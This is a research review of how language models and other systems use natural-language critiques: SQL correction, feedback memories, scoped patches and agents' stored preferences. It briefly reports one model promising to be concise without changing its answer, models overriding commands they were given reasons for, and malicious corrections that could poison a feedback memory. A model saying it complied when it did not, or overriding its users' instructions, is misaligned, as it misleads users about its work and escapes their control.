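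The simulator needed few human examples. When Yan and colleagues kept only 5% to 20% of the SPLASH training data and simulated the rest, the corrector performed almost as well as with the full set. With so little human data, even the plain templates helped, though less than the simulated critiques.

### Rewriting the whole query

*Correcting Semantic Parses with Natural Language through Dynamic Schema Encoding* (Glenn, Dakle and Raghavan, 2023) introduced DestT5, which set the next record on SPLASH. DestT5 writes the corrected query in full instead of predicting edits. One T5 model predicts which tables and columns the correct query will need, and another writes the query. The system corrected 53.4% of the test queries, about 12 points more than NL-EDIT.

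Very little of this accuracy depended on the critiques. When Glenn and colleagues paired each query with a critique of a different query, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. They also report that a T5 model trained only to answer Spider's questions got 50.0% of the test questions right without seeing a faulty query or a critique. A newer model would not have made many of Seq2Struct's mistakes, so it could ignore the critique and answer the question itself.

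Correction accuracy on SPLASH had therefore become a poor measure of whether a model could use a critique. Glenn and colleagues argue that researchers should instead report how much correction adds to the accuracy of a modern parser. By that standard DestT5 did better than NL-EDIT, but its gains also shrank, from 26.2 points for Seq2Struct to 5.7 for RAT-SQL and 2.8 for a larger T5 parser.

The last figure comes from only 112 errors, of which DestT5 corrected 26.1%. One question asked for the best rank among losing players, and the larger T5 parser returned every rank. DestT5 fixed this error when given the critique "Find the minimum loser_rank". Another critique, "Find line_2 as well", was very clear, but DestT5 failed to add the column.

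These results also cast doubt on how much predicting edits helped NL-EDIT. Elgohary and colleagues did not test a version of their model that wrote whole queries. When Glenn and colleagues gave a single T5 model the full schema along with the question, explanation, critique and faulty query, it rewrote 41.2% of the queries correctly, matching NL-EDIT. Yan and colleagues' rewriting model had lower correction accuracy than NL-EDIT but slightly higher Progress, 38.3% against 37.0%, on a filtered version of the data with stricter matching. T5 is a stronger model than BERT, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of predicting edits. Predicting edits may have helped mainly because the models of 2021 were poor at writing SQL.

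### Correction with newer language models

Most recent repair systems rely on feedback from the database instead of a person. A survey, *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025), describes several that run the query, return the result or error message to the model, and ask it to try again. *SQL-Trail* (Hua, Han and colleagues) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its queries this way over several turns. This feedback takes no human time, but it would not help much with the film query, which runs without an error.

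Other systems ask the user a question before the mistake happens. *AmbiSQL* (2025) describes one that looks for ambiguous phrases in a request and offers multiple-choice clarifications. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (2025) describes one that keeps a set of possible queries, each with a probability, and asks the question that is expected to narrow them down most. If the film request could mean names or addresses, the user only has to pick one. But the user can't raise a problem the system hasn't asked about, and being able to do that was the original appeal of critiques.

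A third option is to let people edit the explanation. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (2023) describes STEPS, in which a user changes a plain-English step and a model updates the SQL to match. With a simulated user, STEPS reached 97.9% accuracy on Spider, 31.3 points above NL-EDIT. However, the implied 66.6% for NL-EDIT is its score with EditSQL after a single critique from a crowd worker. *SQLucid* (2024) takes a similar approach on the grounds that open-ended feedback is flexible but hard for a system to interpret.

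At least one system built on large language models still uses explicit edits. *Interactive Text-to-Visualization* (Xiong, Wong and Song, 2025) presents Vis-Edit, which corrects the short, SQL-like programs that produce charts. In one example, a user asked for a chart of allergies, got one of general allergy types, and replied, "I want to visualize the specific allergies instead of the general allergy types." Vis-Edit first identifies the clauses that have to change. A language model then rewrites only those clauses, and a merging step puts them back into the original program. The system does this several times and keeps the most common result.

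Vis-Edit's edits are coarser than NL-EDIT's because it replaces whole clauses instead of single arguments. Vis-Edit was 7.2 to 19.5 points more accurate than the other methods tested, including prompting a language model to reason through the correction. This suggests that limiting a repair to particular clauses can help even a model that can write the whole program.

The test conditions were fairly favorable, though. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all 48,482 critiques with access to the correct program. They average about 42 words, compared with 13 tokens in SPLASH, and the researchers judged 92.5% of those in the test set good enough to guide a repair. The researchers also removed programs that were far from correct. People who have to find the errors themselves would probably write worse critiques.

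*GenEdit*, by Maamari, Landy and Mhedhbi, describes a system for businesses that uses feedback to edit a store of company knowledge. The system draws on this store when it writes queries, so an edit affects later questions as well as the one that went wrong.

The standard tests of interactive querying no longer involve edits. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026) evaluates 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At each turn, a model either asks for clarification or writes a complete query.

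*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test with 600 tasks, each with an ambiguous request and a follow-up. A request might mention "urgent care" without defining it, so the model has to ask what it means. In the more structured of two settings, a model that wrote a wrong query got one chance to revise it after feedback on how the query had run. The table shows the results for three of the seven models.

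| Model | First request completed | Part gained by revising | Both requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 6.2 points | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.3% | 6.7 points | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.5% | 0.7 points | 8.7% |

GPT-5 did better in the other setting, where it could decide when to explore the database and when to ask questions, but it still completed only 17.0% of the tasks. Its main weakness seems to have been conversation. When the researchers gave it clarifying exchanges from two other models, its success rate rose significantly. All these models are from 2025, and the revision step used feedback from running the query rather than a critique, so the small gains don't show how well current models follow written corrections.

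The users were simulated too. Huo and colleagues restricted what their simulator could reveal, because ordinary simulators often gave away parts of the answer. When human experts replaced the simulator on 100 tasks, the seven models' success rates correlated at 0.84 with those from the simulation. That supports using the simulator to compare models, but not necessarily to predict how often a given model would satisfy a real user.

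How much a critique can add now depends heavily on the database. *LuthorSQL* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude Opus answered between about 80% and 97% of single questions correctly, depending on the question set. At 97%, even a perfect corrector could add only three points. But *ACTS-SQL* (2026) cites a score of 25.8% for Claude 4, a 2025 model, on Spider 2.0, a much harder successor to Spider. There is far more to correct on databases like those in Spider 2.0, but a person would also find it hardest to see what went wrong in their queries.

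## Using one critique to fix later errors

The correctors described so far use each critique once. "Address is wrong" repairs the film query but not the next query that returns the wrong column. A general critique, such as "Get in a car before driving", describes a mistake in terms that also fit other outputs. Its scope is the set of cases it should affect. This critique's scope includes a plan for driving to the station, but not a plan for walking there or a golf lesson on driving the ball.

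If each critique fixes only one error, the work of human oversight grows in proportion to the number of errors. The SPLASH workers took about six minutes per example, so at that rate people would need 100,000 hours to critique a million wrong queries. If those errors fell into 1,000 kinds, and one critique were enough for each kind, they would need only 100 hours. To save this time, the system must find the cases where a critique applies and leave the others unchanged.

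### A memory for critiques

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) presented FBNet, which saves general critiques and searches them when a new output appears. It corrects scripts, which are step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as baking a cake. Some steps must follow a set order, and others can come in any order, like putting on a left and a right sock. A base model, proScript, writes the scripts, and its parameters stay fixed. FBNet adds a corrector model that predicts edits, much as NL-EDIT does for SQL, and a feedback memory that stores each critique with the script that prompted it.

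The design assumes that each output script is well formed and nearly right, and that a user can recognise and describe what is wrong with it. It also assumes that a critique of one script fits other scripts with similar errors.

One example starts with the goal "see an alligator".

1. proScript writes a script in which driving to the zoo and getting in the car can happen in either order.
2. The user writes, "Get in a car before driving".
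3. The corrector model predicts an edit that puts getting in the car first, and an ordinary program applies it.
4. FBNet stores the critique with the faulty script.

Suppose proScript later writes a script in which someone drives to the train station and then gets into the car, as it did in another example. FBNet converts this script into a list of numbers, a, and compares it with the list b for each stored script. The comparison uses cosine similarity,

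cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the alligator script reaches the threshold of 0.9, FBNet retrieves its critique. The corrector should then predict the following edit, with no further work from the user:

```
reorder edge between <drive to the train station, get into the car>
```

FBNet compares whole scripts in its search because it hasn't yet identified the error. But the second assumption is about similar errors, which can occur in very different scripts, and scripts that look alike can contain different errors.

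### Results with and without the right critique

Tandon and colleagues trained the corrector on 843 examples and tested it on 545. They mainly measured exact match, the percentage of predicted edits identical to the reference edit. For the reuse test, they altered 72 of the test scripts. They made a simple wording change to about a fifth, such as "carton" for "box", and gave the rest an analogous situation, such as opening an oven door instead of lifting blinds. They mixed the altered scripts with the originals and ran FBNet on them one by one, adding a critique to the memory after each.

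| Critique supplied | Original test | Altered scripts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Irrelevant, from a similar-looking script | 3% | not tested |
| Recalled from memory | not tested | 16.7% |
| The right one | 38.6% | 22.2% |

Unlike DestT5, FBNet clearly relied on the critique's content, so it gains nothing when the search returns the wrong critique. The data contained only scripts that annotators had judged faulty, so the test doesn't show how often a recalled critique would damage a good script.

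Exact match undercounts valid repairs. In one case, the reference edit inserted "open the back door of the car" and the model's edit inserted "open car door", which scored zero. Edits for missing steps almost always failed in this way. The model detected that a step was missing in 65.5% of these cases but matched the reference edit in only 2.8%. When it only had to remove a wrong step, it matched the reference in 63.0% of cases.

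Tandon and colleagues read 50 of the mismatched edits and judged about 52% of them to be valid, either because they used different words or because the script could be fixed in more than one way. If the same share of all mismatches were valid, counting them as correct would add about 32 points to the corrector's accuracy, bringing it to roughly 70%. The models without critiques would presumably also gain something.

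The paper's abstract reports a gain from reuse of up to 7 percentage points, but its results table shows a gain of about 10. The two percentages in the table correspond to roughly 5 and 12 correct scripts out of 72, a difference of 7 scripts, so the abstract's 7 may originally have been a number of scripts.

Recalled critiques produced almost two-thirds of the improvement that the right critiques did. Some altered scripts may have come up before their originals, when the memory held no useful critique. But every altered script had a close relative in the test, and real users' requests might not. These results come from one kind of task and a 2021 model, and they show only that reuse was possible.

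### Explaining the error to a five-year-old

People don't automatically write general critiques. FBNet's critiques came from a dataset that Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) also describe in *INTERSCRIPT*. Crowd workers compared about 400 of proScript's weaker scripts with reference scripts and picked the most important mistake in each. They then described that mistake in four ways, the last of which was an explanation a five-year-old would understand.

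One script for pressing the wrinkles out of a shirt began with putting the shirt on.

| Form of feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| The edit | "Remove node 'put the shirt on'" |
| The location | "The following step is not right: put the shirt on" |
| A specific explanation | "It tells you to iron your shirt while it's still on your body" |
| A general explanation | Ironing the clothes you are wearing will give you "terrible burns" |

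Each of the four forms has 1,553 examples. The researchers added 2,026 distractors, which are critiques that don't apply to the script beside them, and 228 examples of feedback shared between similar scripts. This brought the total to 8,466 examples. FBNet used the general explanations, which were the hardest of the four forms to turn into edits.

A general critique can apply to scripts that look nothing alike. If a script for putting a bag in the trunk never opens the trunk, someone might write that you "cannot keep something if the container is closed". The same critique would help with a script that puts a pizza into a closed oven, though a search for similar scripts could miss the connection.

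General critiques can also be too vague to locate the error. One script had the person walk to the locker room twice, and the critic wrote, "you can't go where you already are". The corrector swapped the two steps instead of removing one. Other critiques sound general but apply only in some situations. One worker, critiquing a script about buying an Xbox, wrote that people who make a transaction "then head to their car", which wouldn't apply to someone shopping online.

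### Correcting the interpretation

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) adapted the feedback memory to GPT-3 without a trained corrector model. GPT-3 gives its interpretation of each question along with its answer, and the user can correct the interpretation. For example, when a user asked for a word similar to "good", GPT-3 offered "wood" as a homophone. The user replied that "similar to" meant "with similar meaning". MemPrompt saved this clarification and added it to the prompt when the user later asked for a word similar to "surprised".

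The user doesn't need to know the right answer to correct GPT-3's interpretation of a question. Someone who wants a synonym can see that GPT-3 has interpreted the question as a request for a homophone without knowing a synonym. The method is less useful when GPT-3 interprets the question correctly but still gets the answer wrong. GPT-3 could also state a wrong interpretation and give a right answer, though Madaan and colleagues found this to be rare in their tasks.

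With simulated users, the share of word questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37% to 98%. Filling the prompt with the most recent feedback instead reached 80%. On word-unscrambling tasks, the two methods scored 90% and 91%, but filling the prompt cost about three times as much.

Moral questions were harder to match. A question about falsifying a time sheet shares few words with one about telling your parents you are studying when you are at a party, but both involve lying to authority. Madaan and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the feedback on a new question, then searched the memory for similar feedback. This raised accuracy from 38.5% to 45.2%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-3 without a memory. Searching by likely feedback is closer to FBNet's assumption about similar errors than searching by the question is.

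*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a system in which a language model saves the lessons of past critiques in files with descriptive names, such as one for film criticism. Before a new task, the model lists the files and opens those that seem relevant. In one case, its score rose from 0 to 9.2 out of 10 after a single round of feedback.

### Stating when a correction applies

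A critic can also state in the correction when it applies. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) used sentences of the form "if c, then q" to correct a model that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. For example, "If food is described as bomb, then food is good" should apply to "The tacos were the bomb" but not to a report that the authorities found a bomb in the restaurant.

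Their system handles the two halves of the sentence separately. A gate estimates the probability g that the condition c holds for the input x. An interpreter predicts a new label from the input and the consequence q. If f(x) is the original model's prediction and I(x, q) is the interpreter's, the final prediction is

g · I(x, q) + (1 − g) · f(x).

Suppose the original model gives the taco review a 0.2 chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 0.95, and the gate is 0.9. The final prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, which equals 0.875. If the gate is 0 for the police report, the original prediction does not change.

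Murty and colleagues trained the gate and interpreter on artificial examples, many with invented words such as "wug", so that the model had to read the patch to know what a word meant. They could then add new patches without further training. Patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2% on reviews containing slang such as "bomb" and "dope", and accuracy stayed at 100% on a control set that used the same words literally. Putting the patches in the prompt instead lowered accuracy to 85.2% on the slang reviews and 70.1% on the control set.

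Patches can save a lot of labelling. On one set of reviews, fine-tuning took more than 100 labelled examples to match the gain from patches. On the slang reviews it took only 16, but fine-tuning also made the model worse on the literal uses.

The gate was less reliable on a harder task, deciding whether a sentence describes a married couple. Seven patches together improved the score from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of the seven lowered it when used alone. When the patches changed a prediction, the chosen patch actually applied to the sentence only 42.9% of the time. The system also uses only one patch per input, and it slows down as its library grows because it has to check every patch.

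In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to image classifiers. The user looks at images the classifier got right and others it got wrong, then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". The completed sentence describes a pattern of errors rather than a fault in a single output. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, recognised sliding doors inside buildings but missed those on cars.

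A separate model measures how well each training image matches the description and splits the images in that class into two groups. The system then retrains the last layer of the classifier to minimise

max(L(matching images), L(other images)),

where L is the average loss on a group. The classifier can no longer do well by getting the indoor doors right and neglecting the cars. Before retraining, the user can see which images match the description and reword it if the split looks wrong. This gives people an unusually direct way to check the scope of a correction.

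Lee and colleagues tested Clarify with 26 non-experts, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets. Retraining with each person's best description raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images by 17.1% on average, so a typical description would probably help less. On one dataset of birds, overall accuracy was lower than with ordinary training (84.1% compared with 96.0%). The researchers themselves found 31 patterns of error in ImageNet. Correcting these raised accuracy on the affected images from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2%.

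### When a correction applies too widely

Most people won't write conditions as careful as those in Murty and colleagues' patches, and a model may ignore even a careful condition. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) study instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". A model overgeneralizes if it also drops emojis from messages to the user's friends.

Their method, C3PO, fine-tunes a model on examples from inside and outside the scope. GPT-4 first lists kinds of request to which the feedback might apply, then writes prompts for each. For feedback that asks for nothing but code in reply to Python coding questions, the prompts include the following:

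| Type of prompt | Example | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| In scope | "Write a basic Queue class in Python" | Change |
| Near scope | "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" | Stay the same |
| Out of scope | "When did the Haitian revolution begin?" | Stay the same |

For each in-scope prompt, the model writes an answer and then revises it to follow the feedback. For the other prompts it only writes its usual answer. Training minimises

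L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out of scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near scope).

The first term uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley-Terry formula, scoring each answer by the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. Training therefore makes the revised answer more probable relative to the original. The other two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, are ordinary fine-tuning on the model's usual answers to keep those answers from changing.

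Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral 7B, a small open model, using 100 pieces of feedback. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback on prompts where it applied (1 is the best possible score) and how much the model's behaviour changed on other prompts (0 is best).

| Method | In-scope improvement | Unwanted change |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
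| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| Fine-tuning on revised and usual answers | 0.367 | 0.133 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The model followed feedback most closely when the feedback was in the prompt, but it also changed many answers it should have left alone, even though the prompt told it to apply the feedback only where relevant. C3PO kept about five-sixths of the improvement and removed 70% of the unwanted change.

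However, GPT-4 determined what was in scope, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. If GPT-4 had misinterpreted what a user meant, C3PO would have learned the wrong scope and still scored well. For example, C3PO has no step for asking whether a user who bans emojis in emails to "my boss" also wants them banned in emails to the boss's boss.

### Stored corrections in current agents

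Assistants now commonly save user preferences and reuse them in later conversations, according to *BenchPreS* (2026). The paper tested whether models apply saved preferences only where they fit, and found that models tend to apply them more or less strongly in all contexts instead of choosing by context. The overgeneralization that Stephan and colleagues found in a small model has therefore persisted in newer systems. *PairPref* (2026) adds that using memory well takes more than finding entries on the same topic, which is roughly what similarity search does.

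A system can also alter a correction while saving it. *MemFail* (2026) tests whether systems store preferences too broadly, such as by saving a liking for sushi as a liking for Asian food, after which no search could recover the original preference.

An agent may not follow a correction even when the system has stored and retrieved it properly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that they often recalled a preference accurately but did not act on it. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this gap with corrections from one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They built 19 new tasks with 29 checks of whether the agent followed the person's known preferences, and averaged the results over six models.

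| What the agent received | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| No past corrections | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit scope and automatic checks | 70.1% |

Choosing the relevant rules did not help here, perhaps because an agent can easily read all 29. The larger gain came from checking the agent's work against the rules. Zhou and colleagues built a system called TellOnce on this finding. It turns each lasting correction into a rule with a scope, conditions and exceptions. A rule may apply everywhere or only to one project, and it stays inactive if the correction's meaning is unclear. Where possible, the system also prepares a check, tests it on invented examples, and has the agent revise any work that fails the check.

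In tests with simulated users on ClawArena, one of the two main benchmarks, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol without memory broke at least one applicable preference in every round. With TellOnce, they did so in 39.2% of rounds, compared with 81.5% for the best competing method. These preferences were mostly about how the user liked things done. When the feedback concerned mistakes in coding tasks, the agent's first attempts at later tasks improved only from 37.0 to 38.6 points. At least in this test, feedback about preferences seems to carry over to later tasks more easily than feedback about errors.

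Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026) report higher figures in *Decision Context*. They tested 71 scenarios in which an agent receives corrections while working on one company and must then apply them to another. Their system rewrites corrections as short commands and delivers each one at the step where it matters. It averaged 95%, compared with 55% for ordinary retrieval of past conversations and 10% with no memory. The same team built the system and the test, so the exact figures may overstate its performance.

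Adding a one-sentence reason to each command left scores unchanged or slightly lower. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found that a model given a reason sometimes overrode the command. If this holds more widely, the explanation in a critique may be more useful for working out when a rule applies than for getting a model to follow it.

Their scenarios also cover several ways a memory can go wrong. In one, a stored correction doesn't apply to the new case. An agent with no memory passes this scenario, but three of the four simpler memory systems they tried scored zero on it. Other scenarios involve corrections that users later replace or withdraw. When two users disagree, the system follows the correction of whoever is asking. If that person has expressed no view, it follows the rule that more corrections support, and if there is no majority, it applies neither.

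*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) studies agents that learn from records of their past work and can repeat their own errors as a result. A user's wrong correction could spread similarly, though the study doesn't involve user corrections.

There is less evidence about corrections written to do harm. Tandon and colleagues warned that adversarial feedback could pollute FBNet's memory, but did not test this. Madaan and colleagues assumed that MemPrompt's users would be honest, but acknowledged that real users might not be and that a malicious one could gain control of a home robot. None of the nine categories in Vahdat and Vaezipoor's test covers malicious corrections. Their rule for settling disagreements counts corrections rather than people, so one persistent user might be able to outvote several others.

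## Whether models act on a correct critique

A critique is useful only if the model acts on it, whether the critique is new or comes from a feedback memory. Testing this involves three questions that are easy to confuse.

| Question | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Did the output improve? | The revision and the original output |
| Did it improve because of the critique? | The revision and another one written without the critique |
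| Did the model carry out the critique in full? | The revision and every point in the critique, plus the parts of the original that should have stayed the same |

Suppose a model rewrites the film query after reading "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations", and the new query returns names. The output has improved, but the model might have made the same change if someone had only told it to look again. If the new query returns both names and addresses, the model has followed half of the critique. If it returns names but drops the condition on "film", the model has followed the critique but introduced a new error.

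DestT5, which corrected queries almost as well when given the wrong critiques, shows why the revision without a critique matters.

### Removing named words

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) began with a task whose results were easy to check. A program generated sentences containing up to ten offensive words, and the researchers told a model to remove up to three specific ones. A revision counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

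| Model | Approximate parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Curie | 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

This test doesn't need a baseline in which the model revises without a critique, because a model that doesn't know which words to remove is unlikely to remove the right ones. Requiring an exact match also checks that the model did everything asked and changed nothing else. Even the largest model failed more than 60% of the time, although the task is simple enough for a text editor's search function. Training the models to follow instructions didn't improve the largest one's results.

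### Summaries that improve without a critique

Summaries are harder to judge because a revision can improve in ways that have nothing to do with the critique. In the 2022 paper, the researchers wrote critiques of InstructGPT's summaries of 100 Reddit posts. The model used each critique to write 20 revisions of the summary, and a program selected the one whose meaning was closest to the critique. The selected revisions addressed at least one point in the critique 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without the critique.

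Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with crowd workers in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. Each worker described the most important shortcoming of a summary. This time the model wrote five refinements, and a language model picked the one that seemed to incorporate the critique best.

| Revision | Addressed the critique's main point | Preferred to the original summary |
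|---|---|---|
| Without the critique | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| With the critique, chosen at random | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| With the critique, best of five | 57.4% | 69.1% |

The gap between 57.4% and 30.8% overstates the effect of the critique, because only the refinements written with it went through a selection step. A fairer comparison is 49.6% with 30.8%, a difference of about 19 points.

If revisions were no better than the originals, people would prefer them half the time. They preferred revisions made without a critique 59.4% of the time, a gain of 9.4 points, and revisions made with one 63.9% of the time, a gain of 13.9. About two-thirds of the improvement that people noticed would therefore have happened without a critique. People often preferred a revision that left the main fault in place.

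The workers who wrote the critiques also wrote their own summaries of at most 48 tokens, and other workers judged that these covered the main point only 74.0% of the time, so it isn't realistic to expect 100% from the refinements. The refinements were good enough for Scheurer and colleagues to fine-tune a model on them, but a large share did not do what the critic had asked.

### How much comes from trying again

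A model solves more problems when it gets several attempts at each, even without feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki et al., 2026) measured this effect with 13 open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. One model, the student, attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, another model, the teacher, writes feedback and the student tries again, up to ten attempts in total. In the control, the student sees its previous attempt and tries again without feedback.

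| Problems | Gain without feedback | Gain with the student's own feedback | Gain with the best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (competition mathematics) | 20.7 points | 24.7 points | 36.9 points |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 points | 23.8 points | 35.1 points |
| Linguini (learning new rules) | 7.6 points | 9.1 points | 17.6 points |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 points | 17.1 points | 23.1 points |

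Trying again accounted for 43% to 56% of the gain with the best teacher. The researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results, so a typical teacher would have added less. A checker also ended the attempts as soon as the student was right, so further attempts could never turn a right answer into a wrong one, a protection that someone using a chat model doesn't have.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) reports a similar figure. In its analysis, feedback drove 47.7% of models' switches from wrong answers to right ones.

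On some tasks, written feedback can help no more than letting the model try again. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 18% of planning puzzles, and did as well by keeping its progress and trying again as it did with the most helpful feedback. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% with suggestions under one style of prompting, but under another it did worse as the feedback became more detailed.

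Critiques matter more when retrying fails. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a model scored 0% with the least informative feedback. Showing it other failed attempts raised its accuracy to 6.65%. Critiques by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than most of those above, raised it to 17%, though most answers were still wrong.

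Cupiał and colleagues also found that differences between students explained 77% to 97% of the variation in gains, while differences between teachers explained only 1% to 12%. Using feedback well is a separate skill from solving problems. GPT-OSS-120B started ahead of Gemma 4 31B on three of the four sets of problems, but Gemma usually gained much more from feedback and finished ahead.

The quality of critiques still matters. The teachers were all language models, and in the main experiment none of them had seen the solutions. When the researchers gave Gemma 4 teachers the answers to the Linguini problems, the students' average success after ten attempts rose from 19.5% to 46.3%.

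### Feedback Friction

If a model fails to improve after a critique, either the critique or the model could be at fault. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out bad critiques by giving the critic the correct answer. A solver model attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini reads the attempt, the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a full worked solution. It then writes feedback that explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and a program masks the answer if the feedback includes it anyway. The solver sees all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, and tries again for up to ten rounds.

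The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. They worked on nine sets of problems covering mathematics, science, general knowledge and multiplication. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off.

Jiang and colleagues compare each result with a target accuracy, which is what an ideal model would achieve if it incorporated all the feedback. The paper refers to its error analysis for the calculation but gives no formula there. The natural reading is

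target = (problems solved + problems unsolved because the model resisted the feedback) / all problems.

If a solver got 80 of 100 problems right, with 15 failures due to resistance and five to bad feedback, the target would be 95% and the shortfall 15 points.

On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below the target, or roughly five to seven of the test's 30 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was smaller, at 3 to 8 points. This is perhaps more surprising, because each question has four options, and a solver that ignored the feedback and tried each option in turn would have had every answer right by the fourth attempt. On multiple-choice tests, models often kept returning to the same one or two options.

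OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the two Claude solvers' remaining failures by cause. It classified 63% to 100% of them as resistance to feedback, depending on the solver and the test, and most of the rest as poor feedback. Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time.

The researchers then tested several possible causes, mostly on Llama models.

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
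|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Average probability of the tokens in the first answer | Did not predict how much the model improved |
| Familiar subjects | Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions | No consistent pattern |
| Longer reasoning | Five-digit and six-digit multiplication | Llama 4 Scout improved more on the six-digit problems |
| Unusually hard questions | Problems that all three Llama models failed, as a share of those any of them failed | 35.7% on AIME, 6.9% on GPQA, 0.7% on five-digit multiplication |

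None of these explains the shortfall. Making the solver's word choice more random over successive rounds barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any the solver had already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. This method avoids known mistakes without requiring the solver to understand the feedback any better.

The solvers did use the feedback. When a bare statement that the answer was wrong replaced the explanations, Llama 4 Maverick's final score fell from 73.3% to about 47% on AIME and from 96.5% to about 86% on GPQA. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports a larger drop in the game of 20 Questions, where Self-Refine, a method in which a model revises its own output, succeeded 73% of the time with feedback in words and 19% with only a yes-or-no signal.

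The term "resistance" also covers failures that look more like inability. In one task, the solvers multiplied five-digit numbers in base 16. The feedback included the partial products, leaving only the final addition, yet no solver got more than 20% right in ten rounds. A solver that can't add in base 16 will fail this task even if it uses the feedback.

The feedback was also unusual because it had to hide the answer. In one example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout said that the Third Agricultural Revolution (the Green Revolution) began with wheat. The feedback hinted that another cereal came first but didn't name it. The model chose wheat again, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Its answer was defensible, and the hint gave no reason to abandon it. A critique such as "I want the name of the locations" leaves a model much less to work out, so the shortfalls on AIME and GPQA probably overstate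 how often a model would fail to follow a critique that contains the fix.

### Later tests of the same problem

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found similar limits in stronger models. They tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The teacher again had private information, such as the solution, but revealed the answer in only about 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but all four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds.

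The paper also shows how a model can accept a critique without acting on it. A user told two leading models to "be concise" after each had written a long explanation. One shortened its explanation, while the other promised to be concise from then on but left its explanation unchanged.

Using feedback appears to be a trainable skill. Klissarov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemini 2.5 Flash on conversations with a teacher, rewarding it when it reached the right answer. After training, its performance over several rounds on a hard mathematics test came close to that of the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models trained on mathematics also got better at using feedback in programming, puzzles and mazes. Before training, the models tended to repeat their first answers.

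Models may repeat a wrong answer partly because it is still in the conversation. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that call software tools and sometimes get an error message back. Before the failure, the call that would fail was never the models' most probable next action. Once the failed call and its error message were in the transcript, the models wrote exactly the same call again in 19% of cases. Most of this effect came from the call itself, and the error message made little difference. These were small models writing short commands, so the same mechanism may not explain why larger models return to a wrong answer in mathematics.

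GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 date from 2025, and Cupiał and colleagues tested only open models, so none of this work measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 use feedback. Those models would solve many of these problems on the first attempt.

### Repairs that automatic judges miss

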